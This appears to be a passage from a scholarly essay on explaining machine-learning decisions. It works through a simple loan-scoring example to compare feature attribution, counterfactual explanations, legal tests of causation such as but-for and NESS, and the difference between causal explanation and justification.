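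The loan shows how much depends on this. The model and the applicant are the same in every row below.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Low income | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 20 | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Average of the four kinds, equally common | 57.5 | 18.75 | 23.75 | 42.5 |
| Low income, clean record | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Higher income, missed payments | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

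All four rows are correct answers to different questions, such as "why 100 rather than 20?" and "why 100 rather than 60?". A lender that wanted to draw attention away from income could pick the third row without stating a false number.

Correlated features create a further problem, because the scores then depend on how missing facts are filled in. Suppose that half of all applicants have both facts and half have neither, so that the average score is 60. An analyst might fill in a missing fact at random, ignoring the other one. Low income then gets 17.5 points and missed payments 22.5, but the calculation uses scores for applicants with only one of the facts, and no such applicants exist. Averaging instead over the real applicants who share the known fact gives each fact 20 points, because either one reveals the other. This method could even give points to a postcode that the formula ignores,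 if the postcode were correlated with low income. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averages over real cases, but several of their shortcuts for computing it treat the features as independent.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They trace the differences between methods to five choices, including the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature and which altered copies count as nearby. If they are right, two methods that disagree about an applicant may be measuring different things, and asking which is correct may be pointless until someone has specified what to measure.

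### Scientific models or explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates and feature scores to scientific models rather than explanations, using Newtonian physics as one example. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers know roughly where Newton's equations stop working, whereas a refused applicant doesn't know where a surrogate does.

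They describe the problem with three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A positive analogy is a property that the model is known to share with the thing it represents, a negative analogy is one it is known not to share, and a neutral analogy is one that nobody has checked. In the surrogate 15 + 37*L* + 47*M*, the positive analogies include that both facts raise the score and that missed payments raise it more. One negative analogy is that low income adds the same amount whether or not there are missed payments. With only four kinds of applicant, an analyst can check every property, so no analogy has to stay neutral. But if an analyst has fitted a surrogate of a large network to applicants who earn about $30,000, the analyst may not know whether the network treats income the same way at $60,000.

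Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want anyone who provides an approximation to state where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. They accept that an approximation can explain if these limits are stated, so they are less hostile to approximations than the contrast between models and explanations suggests. In a later chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt calls approximations tools from which people can derive explanatory statements. This wording seems better, because people can derive both good and bad statements from the same tool. The surrogate above supports the true statement that missed payments counted for more than low income, but also the false statement that a higher income would have saved the applicant 37 points.

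Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare should use models that people can read from the start. She reasons that a fully faithful explanation would be the model itself, so nobody would need the black box if people could understand the explanation, and that any less faithful explanation is wrong somewhere, though the person who receives it may not know where. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded part of this when they introduced LIME, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

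This is good advice for the lender if a readable model predicts about as well as the network. It is less helpful where no readable model comes close, which many developers think is the case for tasks such as translation and image recognition. The dilemma also assumes that any error makes an explanation bad, but some errors are irrelevant to the applicant's question.

### Explaining with deliberate falsehoods

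Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this fact to defend LIME against what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, a surrogate offers an invented rationale and no real understanding, because it computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, since well-regarded scientific models have the same two defects.

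His main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law treats molecules as what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "perfectly elastic spheres" that take up negligible space and don't attract each other, though no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for the molecules' volume and attraction, but the ideal gas law is easier to use and close enough to the truth in a wide range of conditions.

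The philosopher Angela Potochnik gives a more extreme example. Vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed that night. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by using a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and genetic mixing, so the model shows the long-run benefit of returning favours. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

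Fleisher names three things that idealisations do, and he finds all of them in LIME:

- They make a model simple enough to follow. A person can work out a linear equation with pen and paper.
- They mark what makes no difference. When the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, a competent reader knows that attraction hardly matters here. Similarly, LIME greys out the unimportant parts of an image.
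- They isolate one pattern by leaving out other things that do make a difference. LIME ignores what would happen if the applicant's data changed drastically, because small changes are usually of more use to her.

A feature with a score of zero may make no difference, or it may make a large difference outside the region that LIME approximated. The applicant sees only the zero and so cannot tell which is the case. A physicist using the gas law can make the equivalent distinction, because the theory behind the law indicates when attraction between molecules becomes important.

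The defence works when what the model leaves out makes no difference to the question, so whether a falsehood is an idealisation or a mistake depends on the purpose. Dropping the extra 10 points from the loan formula is harmless if we are asking whom the lender refuses, because no decision changes. But if the applicant asks how many points a higher income would take off her score, the shortened formula gives 30 instead of 40. And if the lender moved its cut-off from 50 to 95, the shortened formula would imply that she is approved, although her real score would still mean refusal.

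Fleisher grants that simplicity alone proves little, since it is easy to write a simple model that is false. Surrogates should be tested in the same ways as other scientific models, such as by checking whether their predictions come true. He also concedes that many current uses of these tools may fail, because LIME and SHAP often rank different features as most important for the same output. His argument removes an objection in principle, but researchers still have to test the methods to find out whether any particular set of feature scores can be trusted.

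### Tests on networks with random weights

For images, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. People long judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead compared the maps before and after replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. The networks tested ranged from small ones for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large image classifier.

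Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when the researchers randomised the network, and so did maps from GradCAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a baseline image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the output no longer correlated with the original.

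In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as one might expect if the network had learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. Some maps apparently looked convincing because they traced the outlines in the image.

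*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task. Its tests used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the right label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Its earlier failure therefore applies to the images and tasks used in those tests, and may not be a fixed property of the method. But passing is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

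### Proofs about what scores can reveal

Suppose a score depends only on income, and lower scores are better. An applicant who earns $40,000 scores 50, and the baseline is someone who earns $80,000 and scores 20. Any method that divides the gap between their scores among the features must assign all 30 points to income. In one model, the score falls steadily as income rises. In another, it rises until $45,000 and then falls. Income is assigned 30 points in both, but earning slightly more would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second.

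*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this observation to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap from the baseline, and linear if, when features don't interact, each one's share is what it would be by itself. Suppose an auditor uses only these shares to judge whether a model's output rises or falls with income. The auditor has one guaranteed chance of being right about models whose output rises, and another for models whose output falls. These two chances can add up to at most 1, which is the same total as tossing a coin.

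The theorem concerns the worst case. It assumes that features can take many values and that the class of models is flexible enough to include the worst cases, as the class of neural networks is, so it doesn't apply to the loan score, which uses only two yes-or-no facts. Trained networks might also avoid the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 examples per network. They tested how well each method could be used to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

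This is strong evidence against one common use of feature scores, telling people what to change. It doesn't show the scores are meaningless, since they still divide the gap as defined. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs to find out.

A newer proof, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every pair of features in order). Suppose that missed payments and overdrafts nearly always occur together. One round of training may produce a network that relies mostly on missed payments, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on overdrafts. A ranking that is the same for both networks has to be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. The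 core of the proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

The result matters to a researcher who wants to use a ranking to learn which factors predict default in general. It matters less to the refused applicant, because a ranking can be faithful to the network that scored her even if next year's version would work differently.

### What a modelling standard would require

If surrogates and feature scores are models, they should come with the information that makes a model usable. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on feature scores, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the numbers. Mittelstadt and colleagues want the people affected to receive such information too, including the range of cases that an approximation covers and the reason for choosing that range. For the refused applicant, a minimal version might look like this:

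| Item | What the lender would state |
|---|---|
| Question | Why 100 points rather than 20? |
| Baseline | An applicant with a higher income and a clean record |
| Shares | Low income 35, missed payments 45 |
| Domain | All four kinds of applicant |
| Error | None for her or the baseline, 5 points too high for the other two kinds |

For a large network, the domain would be narrower, for example applicants who earn within $5,000 of her income. The lender would have to estimate the error by comparing the surrogate with the network on fresh cases. LIME already allows this, because the altered copies it uses to fit the surrogate also show how well the surrogate fits. A lender that found a large error would have to narrow the domain, choose another kind of surrogate or admit that it has no simple explanation.

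Even with all five items, the statement could mislead the applicant about her prospects, because the shares don't show that either fact alone was enough for a refusal.

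## Counterfactual explanation and causation in law

We can test whether the refused applicant would have been approved with a higher income by changing the income in her file and running the model again. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation around such changes. On his interventionist account, we explain an outcome by showing how it would change under interventions, which set one variable from outside and leave the rest of the system to respond. The account correctly implies that the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole.

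Intervening on a variable is different from learning its value. Suppose that unstable work often leads to both low income and missed payments. An analyst who learns that an applicant has a high income can expect her to have missed fewer payments. If the analyst instead types a higher income into her file, her payment record stays the same. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) represents such systems with structural equations, each of which determines one variable from others. To intervene on income, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and solves the other equations as before.

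Several philosophers have applied this framework to machine learning. Buijsman writes that Watson and Floridi (2021) and his own earlier paper (2022) both base their accounts of explanation on Woodward's theory and on structural equations. Other researchers have turned similar theories into software that answers why-questions about a model's outputs. Biswas and colleagues (2022) started from Buijsman's account, and Geiger and colleagues (2023) started from theoretical work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

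An interventionist explanation of the loan score can be complete, because the four-row table gives the score after every possible intervention. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many results to list, so somebody has to select a few.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people about a small change that would have given them a different result. Their example is a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states that a model returned an output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different output if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The recipient doesn't need to know how the model works inside.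 Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

To find the change, a computer keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an altered input *x*′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real input, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the output she wanted. The first term penalises outputs far from the wanted one, and the second penalises distance from the real input. The program repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. The distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest as a starting point is

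*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the middle value of feature *k*. Suppose that a lender would approve someone if she earned $6,000 more or owed $2,000 less. In dollars, the change in debt is smaller. But if the typical deviation is $12,000 for income and $2,500 for debt, the distances are 0.5 and 0.8, and the program reports the change in income. This distance also tends to produce changes to only a few features, which makes the result easier to put into words.

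Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search returned students with a race value of 0.3, although only 0 and 1 were meaningful. After they restricted race to those two values, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. The distance based on typical deviations gave more sensible results. For example, one Black student would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

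This is direct evidence that the prediction for that student depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals involved only the exam, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race made no difference to those students' predictions. A counterfactual describes some of the facts on which an output depends, and a search for the smallest change stops before finding them all.

The refused applicant could be approved only with both a higher income and no missed payments, so her counterfactual explanation is that she would have received the loan if she had met both conditions. If she knows that this is the smallest sufficient change, she can work out that neither improvement alone would have been enough. However, she could easily misread the explanation as meaning that the lender refused her only because she had both problems.

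### Two fires

Lawyers have long used a counterfactual test for causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the "but-for" test as dominant in Anglo-American criminal law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligent injury. A court asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's action. If she would have suffered it anyway, the action was not a cause.

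The standard difficulty for the but-for test is a case with two fires. Two people independently start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. Removing either one would not have saved the house, so under the test neither fire was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Courts do not accept the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold both people liable if both were at fault, and they almost always hold the person who started one fire liable even if the other had a natural origin.

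Richard Wright proposed a test in 1985 that fits these rulings. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to earlier work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie and by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The name NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and one can apply the test in three steps:

1. Find a set of conditions that actually existed and that together were enough for the result.
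2. Take the suspected cause out of the set.
3. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the suspected cause was a cause.

For the first fire, the set might contain that fire, the dry timber and the wind, but not the second fire. Together these conditions are enough to burn the house down, but they would not be enough without the first fire. The first fire was therefore necessary for the set to be sufficient, even though the house would have burned without it. The same reasoning applies to the second fire, so both were causes.

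Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test is a special case of the NESS test and works only when there is no overdetermination. Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported that scholars regarded NESS as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's analysis, and that no critic had undermined its central idea. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claimed that the test was generally accepted among academics and increasingly accepted by courts that know of it. Wright is not a neutral judge of his own test, but the two-fires case does seem to require something like it.

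### The overdetermined refusal

The loan refusal has the same structure. The lender refuses applicants who score 50 or more, and this applicant would have scored 60 without her low income and 50 without the missed payments. Neither fact is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, but both are causes under NESS. Low income brings any applicant's score to at least 50, so it is enough for a refusal when combined with the formula and the cut-off, which are not enough on their own. The same holds for missed payments.

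Computer scientists have tried to define causes of single events more precisely. Under the definitions that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, a fact or combination of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold: it and the outcome both occurred; changing it would change the outcome under some permitted setting of the other variables; and no part of it meets the first two conditions alone. The definitions differ in which settings they permit.

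The original version, from 2001, allows the other variables to take values they did not actually have, subject to a further check. We can therefore suppose that the applicant had a clean record. Low income then makes the difference between 50 and 20, so it is a cause, and missed payments are a cause by the same argument. In Halpern's modified version, the other variables can be held only at their actual values. With the missed payments in place, a higher income still leaves her at 60. Low income and missed payments are therefore each only part of the cause, which is the two together.

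Halpern sees this as an advantage because the modified definition distinguishes cases where either fact is enough from cases where both are needed. If the lender's cut-off were moved to 95, the applicant's 100 points would still lead to a refusal, but fixing either problem would now prevent it.

| Test applied to the refusal | Cut-off at 50 | Cut-off at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither fact is a cause | Each is a cause |
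| NESS | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl's original definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's modified definition | The pair is the cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ each | 1 each |
| Smallest change for approval | Both facts | Either fact |
| Shapley shares of the score | 35 and 45 | 35 and 45 |

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's modified definition of actual causation to a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist. It calculates each fact's degree of responsibility by dividing 1 by the sum of the number of facts in the cause and the number of other variables that must be held fixed. In this case the cause consists of two facts, the lightning and the arson, and nothing is held fixed, so each has a degree of responsibility of ½.

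The Shapley shares in the last row are the same for both cut-offs, although the applicant's situation is very different. This is because they divide the gap between 20 and 100 points, which does not depend on the cut-off. If the Shapley rule is applied to the decision instead, with a refusal counted as 1 and an approval as 0, each fact still gets ½ in both columns. Feature attribution therefore cannot show whether the applicant has to fix one problem or two. Unlike the causal tests, however, the shares do show that missed payments contributed more points than low income.

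It also matters whether the applicant asks about her refusal or her score. Both facts are but-for causes of her scoring exactly 100, since removing either one would have changed the score. Sander Beckers discusses a similar case from Halpern and Pearl in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). Heavy rain in April prevents a forest from catching fire in May, and it burns in June instead. It would be odd to say that the rain caused the fire, but it did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May. "A refusal" covers several possible scores, here 50, 60 and 100, just as "a fire in May or June" covers fires in either month. A lender that presents the causes of a score as the causes of a refusal has changed what is being explained.

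### When two programs make the same decisions

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with two checks. The program first looks for missed payments and refuses the application if it finds any. It checks income only if it finds none. All four decisions stay the same, but the program never checks the refused applicant's income, so her missed payments caused the refusal and her low income did not.

Halpern uses a well-known example with this structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. To identify the cause correctly, a causal model has to include intermediate events, such as whether each rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, so we keep that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy had not thrown. The bottle then stays whole, which makes her throw a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw. Courts likewise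 hold the person whose act did the damage liable, rather than the person whose act came too late.

The two-check program and the formula have identical counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues present leaving the black box closed as an advantage of their method, and it may be one for someone who wants advice. But finding out what actually caused a decision sometimes requires knowing which steps the program carried out.

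Including intermediate steps also creates a problem, because the result can depend on which ones the analyst includes. Suppose the lender's system uses three reason codes, "income only", "payments only" and "both", and refuses an application if any code is on. For our applicant, only "both" is on. If we keep the other two off and raise her income, "both" switches off and nothing triggers a refusal. Low income is now a cause by itself, even on the modified definition. Halpern, who gives a forest-fire version of this example, considers it a feature of the definition. An analyst who includes such variables presumably cares how the outcome came about and not just whether it did.

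This defence is reasonable for a neutral analyst, but a lender could choose the variables that suit it. One safeguard would be to allow as variables only steps that the system really carries out. Treating each term of the original formula as a separate variable changes nothing. Keeping the 40 points for missed payments fixed still leaves the applicant at 60, and the pair is still the cause.

### Whether inputs cause outputs

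A more basic objection to applying legal tests to a model comes from the account of causation that Wright and Puppe defend, which goes back to John Stuart Mill. In this account, a set of conditions is sufficient because of a law of nature learned from observation, and purely mathematical relations don't qualify. The loan formula is such a relation, so on this view it cannot make low income a cause of anything.

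One reply starts from Buijsman's distinction between a model and the machine that runs it. The applicant's complaint concerns a real event, in which a computer read her file and the lender sent a letter. NESS can apply to that event without any claim that numbers cause other numbers. As long as the machine works properly, the formula still shows what the machine would have done with a different file.

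### Changing the input and changing the world

A further objection is that a true counterfactual explanation may not give people what computer scientists call recourse, the ability to reverse a decision by their own actions. For example, an applicant with a low income and a clean record scores 50. The lender truthfully tells him that he would have scored 20 with a higher income. He moves to another city for a better job and misses two payments during the expensive move. His income is now higher, but his score is 60.

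The original statement correctly described how the model would respond to changing one input while holding the other fixed. But the applicant could only act in the world, where changing his job affected both inputs. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest calculating some changes together, such as a change of career and the higher income it would bring. The Norwegian research centre BigInsight likewise states in slides from 2021 that a good counterfactual should respect causal constraints and propose changes the person could actually make.

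Wachter and colleagues nevertheless defend leaving causal relations between the inputs out of the basic method. Counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data, and correcting a wrong entry changes only that entry. They also point out that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to a lay person. The argument about errors seems right. If an applicant's file includes someone else's missed payments, she wants to know what the model would return without them, and what might have led her to miss payments is irrelevant. But neither argument helps someone planning what to do next, which was one of the three purposes of the proposal. Wachter and colleagues concede that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, may need a causal model.

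A lender may also use a different model to assess the next application. Retraining the model every year can make last year's advice useless. The lender could promise to honour the advice for a limited time, but that promise would not be part of the explanation.

### Inputs that rarely occur apart

Correlated inputs cause problems even when the goal is only to understand the model. Wachter and colleagues applied their method to a model of diabetes risk whose inputs included age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. A search that treats such inputs as independent may propose combinations that hardly any real person has. In image recognition, the same kind of search often finds a change that is too small for people to see but gives the image an entirely different label. Wachter and colleagues think this happens because the altered images lie just outside the space of real images. In their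 view, a counterfactual has to describe a case that is possible as well as close to the original, and they called for more research before anyone relies on the method for images.

BigInsight lists the common remedy of accepting only counterfactuals in regions with many real cases. This makes the advice more realistic, but it can hide overdetermination. Suppose every past applicant had either both problems or neither. The restricted search could then only show the effect of removing both together. To learn whether low income alone was enough, someone has to run the model on an invented applicant with only that problem.

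This is harmless with the loan formula, which gives 50. A network trained on those applicants would also return a number, but nothing in its training data would determine that number. Another network, trained on the same data from different starting weights, might return 40. Low income would then be sufficient for refusal in one network but not in the other, even though the two networks agree on every real applicant.

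### Rules for selecting causes

Even when these problems have been dealt with, a single decision usually has many correct counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, because the closest may involve something the person cannot change. They say the choice should depend on the circumstances, including what the person can do and what the law requires the lender to disclose. Offering several counterfactuals answers the objection that one is too narrow, but the lender still chooses which to give and could mention an applicant's income while leaving out her sex.

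Courts face a similar surplus of possible causes. The lender would not have refused the applicant if she had never applied, or if it had set its cut-off above 100. Both conditions pass the but-for test, but nobody would cite either as the cause. Hart and Honoré wanted to explain how lawyers separate causes from other conditions. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), they held that courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary causal judgments.

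Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies abnormality and choice as the two main principles of commonsense causation, and argues that experimental psychology supports both. The abnormality principle favours conditions that depart from the usual course of things. In a house fire, it favours a dropped match over oxygen, which is also necessary but is normally present. The choice principle favours voluntary human actions. If someone carelessly leaves petrol in a shed and a stranger later sets fire to it on purpose, the person who left it is generally not liable, because the stranger's act breaks the chain of causation.

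These principles would need changes before they could be applied to lending. If most applicants have low incomes, judging by abnormality would make the missed payments the cause of the refusal. That explanation may sound natural, but it is poor advice, since an applicant who cleared her record would still score 50 and be refused again. Other legal rules also depend on what the law uses causation for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly impose no liability when each of two failures to act would have been enough for the harm. A missed payment is a failure to act, yet it adds its 40 points like any other input. Some legal rules are also imprecise. According to the encyclopedia, there is no clear general definition of "proximate cause", the term lawyers use for a cause close enough to the harm to make someone liable.

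Interpretability research could more usefully borrow the law's separation between finding causes and deciding which of them matter. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarise American law, used to treat the two together. As Wright and Puppe note, the third *Restatement* of tort law uses "factual causation" for what contributed to an injury and "scope of liability" for how far the defendant is legally responsible for it.

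Suppose that the missed payments in the applicant's file belong to another customer. Under the but-for test, the lender can argue that its mistake did not cause the refusal, because her low income would have led to one anyway. Under NESS, the false entry was a cause of the refusal. The lender may still have a defence, since the law sometimes limits responsibility for an injury that would almost certainly have happened anyway, but it must first admit that the false entry contributed to the decision. The applicant would then learn about the mistake, which an explanation that mentioned only her income would not reveal.

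Lenders could explain their decisions in the same order, first listing the facts that meet the NESS test and then stating which of these they emphasise and by what rule, for example "the changes that applicants most often manage within a year". Fixing the rule in advance would make it harder for lenders to select causes in their own interest. A fact such as the applicant's sex would appear on the list whenever it contributed. The list would be difficult to complete for a large model, because 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ subsets and no computer can check them all. The lender would have to limit its search and state the limits, much as it would have to state the domain of a surrogate.

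## Reasons and justification in law

The refused applicant may accept that her missed payments added points to her score but still object that the lender had no right to count them, or to count them so heavily. A list of the facts that contributed to the refusal does not answer this objection. Judges and officials regularly face such objections, and legal theorists have written much about what an adequate answer requires.

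### Causes, motives and justifications

Suppose a judge sends a burglar to prison for three years. One explanation is that she was tired and gives longer sentences when tired, which would be a cause of the sentence. Another is that she expected the burglar to offend again, which would be the reason she acted on. A lawyer might point out that the law allows up to five years for a second burglary. That would help to justify the sentence even if the judge never thought of it.

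In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) distinguishes causal, intentional and normative explanations. In her example, Aruna is ill and so fails to collect a friend from the airport. The illness caused the failure, but it wasn't a reason Aruna acted on.

In the loan case, the formula gives a cause of the refusal. The lender's motive might be to avoid people likely to default. A justification would have to show that missed payments indicate default and that a lender is allowed to refuse people on that basis.

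Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that a model can have motives. She compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Any reasons would belong to the company that built or used the system, and finding a fact that made a difference to the decision doesn't reveal them. For example, a short loan history may have made the difference to a mortgage refusal. Loan history might count because a long one indicates responsible borrowing, or only because a long one tends to go with wealth. Taylor thinks the second basis is arguably less fair, but the applicant would receive the same explanation in both cases.

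### Why a causal account is not a justification

The argument that explaining a model's output does not justify the decision has roughly these steps:

1. A causal account of the refusal states which facts about the applicant entered the model and how her score depended on them.
2. To justify the refusal, the lender must show that it was entitled to count those facts and to give them that much weight.
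3. Whether it was entitled depends on a standard, such as a law or a principle of fairness, and usually also on facts about borrowers in general.
4. The causal account does not include the standard, and it would be just as true if the lender had violated it.
5. So the causal account does not justify the refusal.

We can test step 4 by having *M* stand for sex, with 1 for women and 0 for men, instead of missed payments. The four scores stay the same, and so does every calculation of what would have happened with different inputs. The causal account is as complete as before, but few people would say the lender was entitled to add 40 points because an applicant is a woman.

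The same is true of the weight. If missed payments added 15 points instead of 40, an applicant with a higher income and missed payments would score 35 and get the loan. Under the actual formula, he scores 60 and is refused. The two formulas are equally easy to explain. Choosing between them requires knowing how often such people default and how much risk a lender should have to accept.

A defender of causal accounts could add the model's training history, for example that borrowers with missed payments defaulted much more often in the lender's records. This provides some of the missing facts about borrowers, but not the standard. Sex might also predict default in those records, but that alone wouldn't entitle the lender to use it.

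Causal accounts are still important under this argument because they can refute a justification. If the lender claims to have ignored race, and changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision, the claim is false. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that people can run this test without knowing how the system works inside. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* says that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. If so, the explanations it produces are only part of what people need.

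### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

People often supply the missing standard without noticing. "Missed payments added 40 points" sounds like a justification because it is easy to imagine why someone who has missed payments might miss more. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a model to a judgment about it.

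"The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems that people often conflate when they call a model "unexplainable." A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice, as in a network with a billion weights. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't think of a sensible reason why they should hold, as in a one-line formula that adds 40 points to an applicant's score for applying after midnight.

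A simplified copy of a model can help only with inscrutability. It may let the applicant predict her score, but if the original contains the rule about midnight, a good copy will too.

Selbst and Barocas argue that allowing lenders to use only variables that cause default would not necessarily make their rules intuitive, because the causes of human behaviour, such as mood, sleep and food, can be as complicated and surprising as any correlation. They also think people value machine learning partly because it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed. Intuition can help people recognise rules that are obviously good or bad, but it is a poor guide for judging rules that are merely strange.

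For such rules, they recommend looking at how developers made the model. The lender would document which records it used, which alternatives it tried and rejected, and what constraints it worked under. This would help the applicant challenge the 40 points, since she could learn, for example, that nobody had tested a smaller number. However, careful developers can still produce an unfair rule, so documentation is better seen as evidence for a justification than as the justification itself.

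### When the law requires an explanation

Explanations take time and effort, and legal systems do not require them for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society usually expects an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, knowing whether it was wrong would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was.

Their examples from American law show how much the requirement varies:

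- A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation.
- Nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, partly because jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones.
- A government agency must publicly explain a new policy, but courts then presume that its individual decisions under the policy are correct.
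- A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone has to pay however good its reasons for the design were. Lawyers call this strict liability.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a human to explain it. This would prevent a lender from avoiding its duty to explain by handing decisions to a model.

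The refused applicant easily meets the first two conditions, because the decision affects her and the lender could reverse it. A ground for suspicion is harder to establish. She might have one if she knew that someone with the same income and payment record had received a loan. But applicants don't see each other's files, so without an explanation she may be unable to find out that she has a reason to demand one.

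### The moral case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation does not depend on existing law. She holds that people have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes having some influence on the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes corrected. The interest is especially important where an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Explanations are necessary to protect this interest, and institutions can provide them without too great a burden, so she concludes that people have a right to them.

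Much of the argument depends on showing that explanations are necessary, because other evidence might be enough. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a complaint of discrimination. The evidence was enough in this case, but Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh argues that most people would not have realised what the test result meant without being told why the employers considered it relevant.

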